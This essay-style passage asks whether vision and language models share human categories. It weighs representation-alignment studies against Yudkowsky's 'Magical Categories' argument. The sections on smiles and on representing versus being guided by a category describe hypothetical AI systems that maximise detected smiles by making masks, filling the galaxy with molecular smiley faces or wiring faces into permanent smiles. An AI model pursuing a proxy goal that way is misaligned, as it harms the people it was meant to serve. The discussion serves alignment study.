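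These results leave room for shared categories, because categories depend more on what belongs together than on exact distances. It is less clear how fine the shared categories are. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test with more items to choose from. The score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With so many items, the photograph closest to a given car's photograph may show another car in the same pose, while the caption closest to that car's caption may describe the same model of car. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept much higher scores, of 0.35 to 0.62, so more items alone don't explain the fall.

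Most of the matches remaining at a score of 0.008 were near-duplicates, such as two crops of the same photograph, so the earlier calculation's estimate of agreement about some 12,000 small groups is far too high. When Koepke and colleagues always counted the closest 1% of items as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

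Their results on ImageNet are less clear-cut. When models ranked photographs within a class by similarity, agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the agreement among vision networks. For similarities between classes, it was about 84% of the agreement between the least similar pair of vision networks. The models may therefore share more detail than their nearest neighbours suggest, although the figure was only 51% to 58% when all photographs were ranked together.

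*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the direction from one item to another instead of the items' positions, and reports that models share this structure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

### Agreement between models and agreement with people

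Two models can resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Network size can inflate CKA, so the exact figures may not mean much, but untrained models can only be alike because of their design and their inputs. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped words about related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. This suggests that much of the similarity between models comes from which words appear together in the training text.

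The training data are also largely human products. A comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that a system that has to predict English captions is rewarded for learning English categories. Even photographs without captions show what people chose to photograph, and cameras record colour in a way that suits human eyes. Huh and colleagues found that they could roughly recover the layout of human colour perception either from which colours appear together in images or from which colour words appear together in text. The agreement is impressive, but people shaped both sources of data.

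Similar structure also doesn't determine what a model's categories are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies an old puzzle from philosophy, the disjunction problem. If the same internal state occurs when a model sees a dog and when it sees a fox at dusk, the state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a fox at dusk". Two models could share the state without that determining which it represents, just as the four labelled fruits didn't determine what "apple" meant. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that models could share distinctions that nobody can translate into human concepts.

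### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then have happiness, as recognised by the first machines, as their basic goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Magical Categories* (2008) that the training examples would not convey the category Hibbard had in mind.

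In Yudkowsky's illustration, a system learns from pictures of smiles as positive examples and pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative examples. It later encounters a molecule-sized smiley face. All the training data are consistent with either counting the molecule as a smile or excluding it. If the system counts it and maximizes the number of smiles, it might fill the galaxy with such molecules.

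Hibbard replied in *Reply to AIRisk* that this assumes a system intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answers that telling two things apart doesn't determine whether they belong to the same category. He is clearly right, since people can tell a robin from a penguin and still call both birds.

The more ambitious part of the argument concerns values. Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard excludes the molecule because it isn't what he wants a machine to make, while someone sorting paintings would say the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, even though she is only paint. If the boundary depends on what people want, a learner can't find it by choosing the simplest rule that fits the pictures. People may not have considered the relevant reasons yet. A system couldn't learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether to switch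 off life support for a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody there faced that decision.

"Smile" is a poor example here because "an expression on a living human face" is a fairly simple rule that excludes the molecule. Happiness is a better one, because people disagree about whether a contented drug user or someone happily deceived has the kind of happiness worth promoting, and pictures of faces contain almost no information about that. So the argument shows that a small set of labelled pictures is not enough, but leaves open whether richer data would be.

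### Other needs and other senses

Nonmoral categories can also depend on what people use them for. *Carving joints into nature* (Dubova and Goldstone, 2023) describes how chemists have proposed hundreds of alternatives to Mendeleev's periodic table that group the elements differently or arrange them in spirals, circles and pyramids. One table for earth scientists groups the elements by geological instead of chemical behaviour. Earth scientists know the same facts as chemists but need to make different predictions.

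Dubova and Goldstone also argue that accepted categories influence the evidence for them. Scientists measure the features that separate their categories more carefully than other features, and seldom look for differences between things they already class together. A category's long survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the category matches a division in nature.

A similar argument starts from differences in the senses. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the part of the world that an animal can perceive. A tick senses differences in heat, for example, and a bat senses echoes. A learner that can't detect colour has no reason to group things by colour, however intelligent it is.

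The periodic tables are also some evidence for convergence, because most of them rearrange the same elements. A geologist and a chemist may group the elements differently but still agree that iron and calcium are different elements. Nature seems to limit the choice of categories much more tightly in some areas than in others, so different learners should agree about iron more readily than about furniture, a category that exists because people sit, sleep and store things in houses.

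### Human categories as facts about people

A system without human needs or senses can still learn human categories if it can learn them as facts about people. Text contains arguments about happiness, drugs and deception as well as labels. To predict how people would continue a sentence about a microscopic smiley face, a language model has to learn that most people wouldn't call it happy. The evidence in Yudkowsky's 2008 example is much poorer in this respect than the evidence language models now use.

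This reply weakens the claim that learners will never acquire such categories, but it doesn't make the categories natural in Wentworth's sense. A learner that studied the same planet without people would have no reason to form the category "furniture". The category becomes useful when there are people whose words and actions it helps predict. Text also omits whatever people have not yet decided, so when a new technology creates a case that nobody has considered, there may be no human answer for the learner to predict.

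### Representing a category and being guided by it

Suppose a system can either cheer up one person, which produces one smile, or manufacture 1,000 smiling masks. If its goal is to maximise the number of smiles its detector counts, and the detector counts masks, it will make the masks. It will do this even if it can distinguish masks from happy people, because happiness isn't part of its goal.

A system can therefore learn a category without using it to choose actions. AlexNet often failed to use the information it had about shape, and GPT-4o often failed to use what it had about the properties of numbers. A very intelligent system would surely be able to represent the difference between a smile and a molecule, but Hibbard's objection doesn't show that it would use that difference to choose actions.

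Yudkowsky also argues, at the end of the essay, that a system could learn the right category and still have the wrong goal. If it learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles, and had smiles as its goal, it would behave well only while pleasing people was the easiest way to produce smiles. With better technology, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and copy them.

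Still, what a system already represents can affect which goal it learns from examples. In the experiment with old bird names, fine-tuning appeared to build on a distinction between centuries that the model had already learned. A system that already has a good concept of happiness might connect examples of happy people with that concept, while a system starting from raw pixels would have to use the shape of a mouth instead. But the first system would also have the concept "whatever the people labelling these pictures would call happy". The two concepts agree on every example that the labellers judge correctly, so only an example they misjudge would distinguish the concepts.

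### Central cases and borders

Two learners can agree about typical cases and still disagree widely about where a category ends. Suppose ordinary members of two categories lie along a line, one category centred on 0 and the other on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If one learner puts the boundary at 4 and the other puts it at 6, they classify everything between 4 and 6 differently, but only about 3 in 100,000 ordinary items fall in that range.

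If nothing lies in that gap, the difference hardly matters. The argument for convergence is strongest in this case, because the clusters exist whoever looks at them. But people can put things in the gap. Life support, for example, created patients with some features of the living and some of the dead. A system that searches for whatever takes the fewest resources to produce on one side of its boundary may also end up in the gap, because it is no longer choosing among ordinary items. Agreement on ordinary photographs or sentences is poor evidence of agreement on items in the gap.

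### What each side predicts

If Wentworth is right, learners should find human categories even in data that people did not select, label or describe. Researchers could train networks on unedited recordings from sonar or other sensors and see whether trees, rocks and animals emerge as separate categories. Ideally, they would predict in advance which categories should appear. To make such predictions, Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that directly measures the natural abstractions in an environment. Without one, supporters can wait to see which categories learners share and then call those categories natural.

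Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that vision and language models will agree more as they improve. When Koepke and colleagues measured improvement by tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models did not continue the original trend, though the trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text. They kept the vision networks fixed, so improving both kinds of model together could still produce closer agreement. Huh and colleagues also found that fuller captions increased agreement, as expected if missing information were the obstacle. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, the gains stopped at about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions isn't the whole explanation.

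The argument from purposes implies that a learner will form different categories from the same observations if it has different things to predict. This is easy to test by changing only the training task. The categories that stay the same across tasks would be the more informative result, because they are the best candidates for natural categories.

Researchers can't yet test what a system able to rebuild the galaxy would count as a smile, but they could test a smaller version of Yudkowsky's claim. They could teach a model some categories that depend on human values and others that don't, with equal numbers of examples, and then test it on unusual cases about which people agree. If Yudkowsky is right, the model will make more errors on the categories that depend on values, and further ordinary examples will do little to reduce them. A language model would have to be tested on cases that nobody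 had written about, because it may exclude the molecular smiley face only because *Magical Categories* was in its training data.
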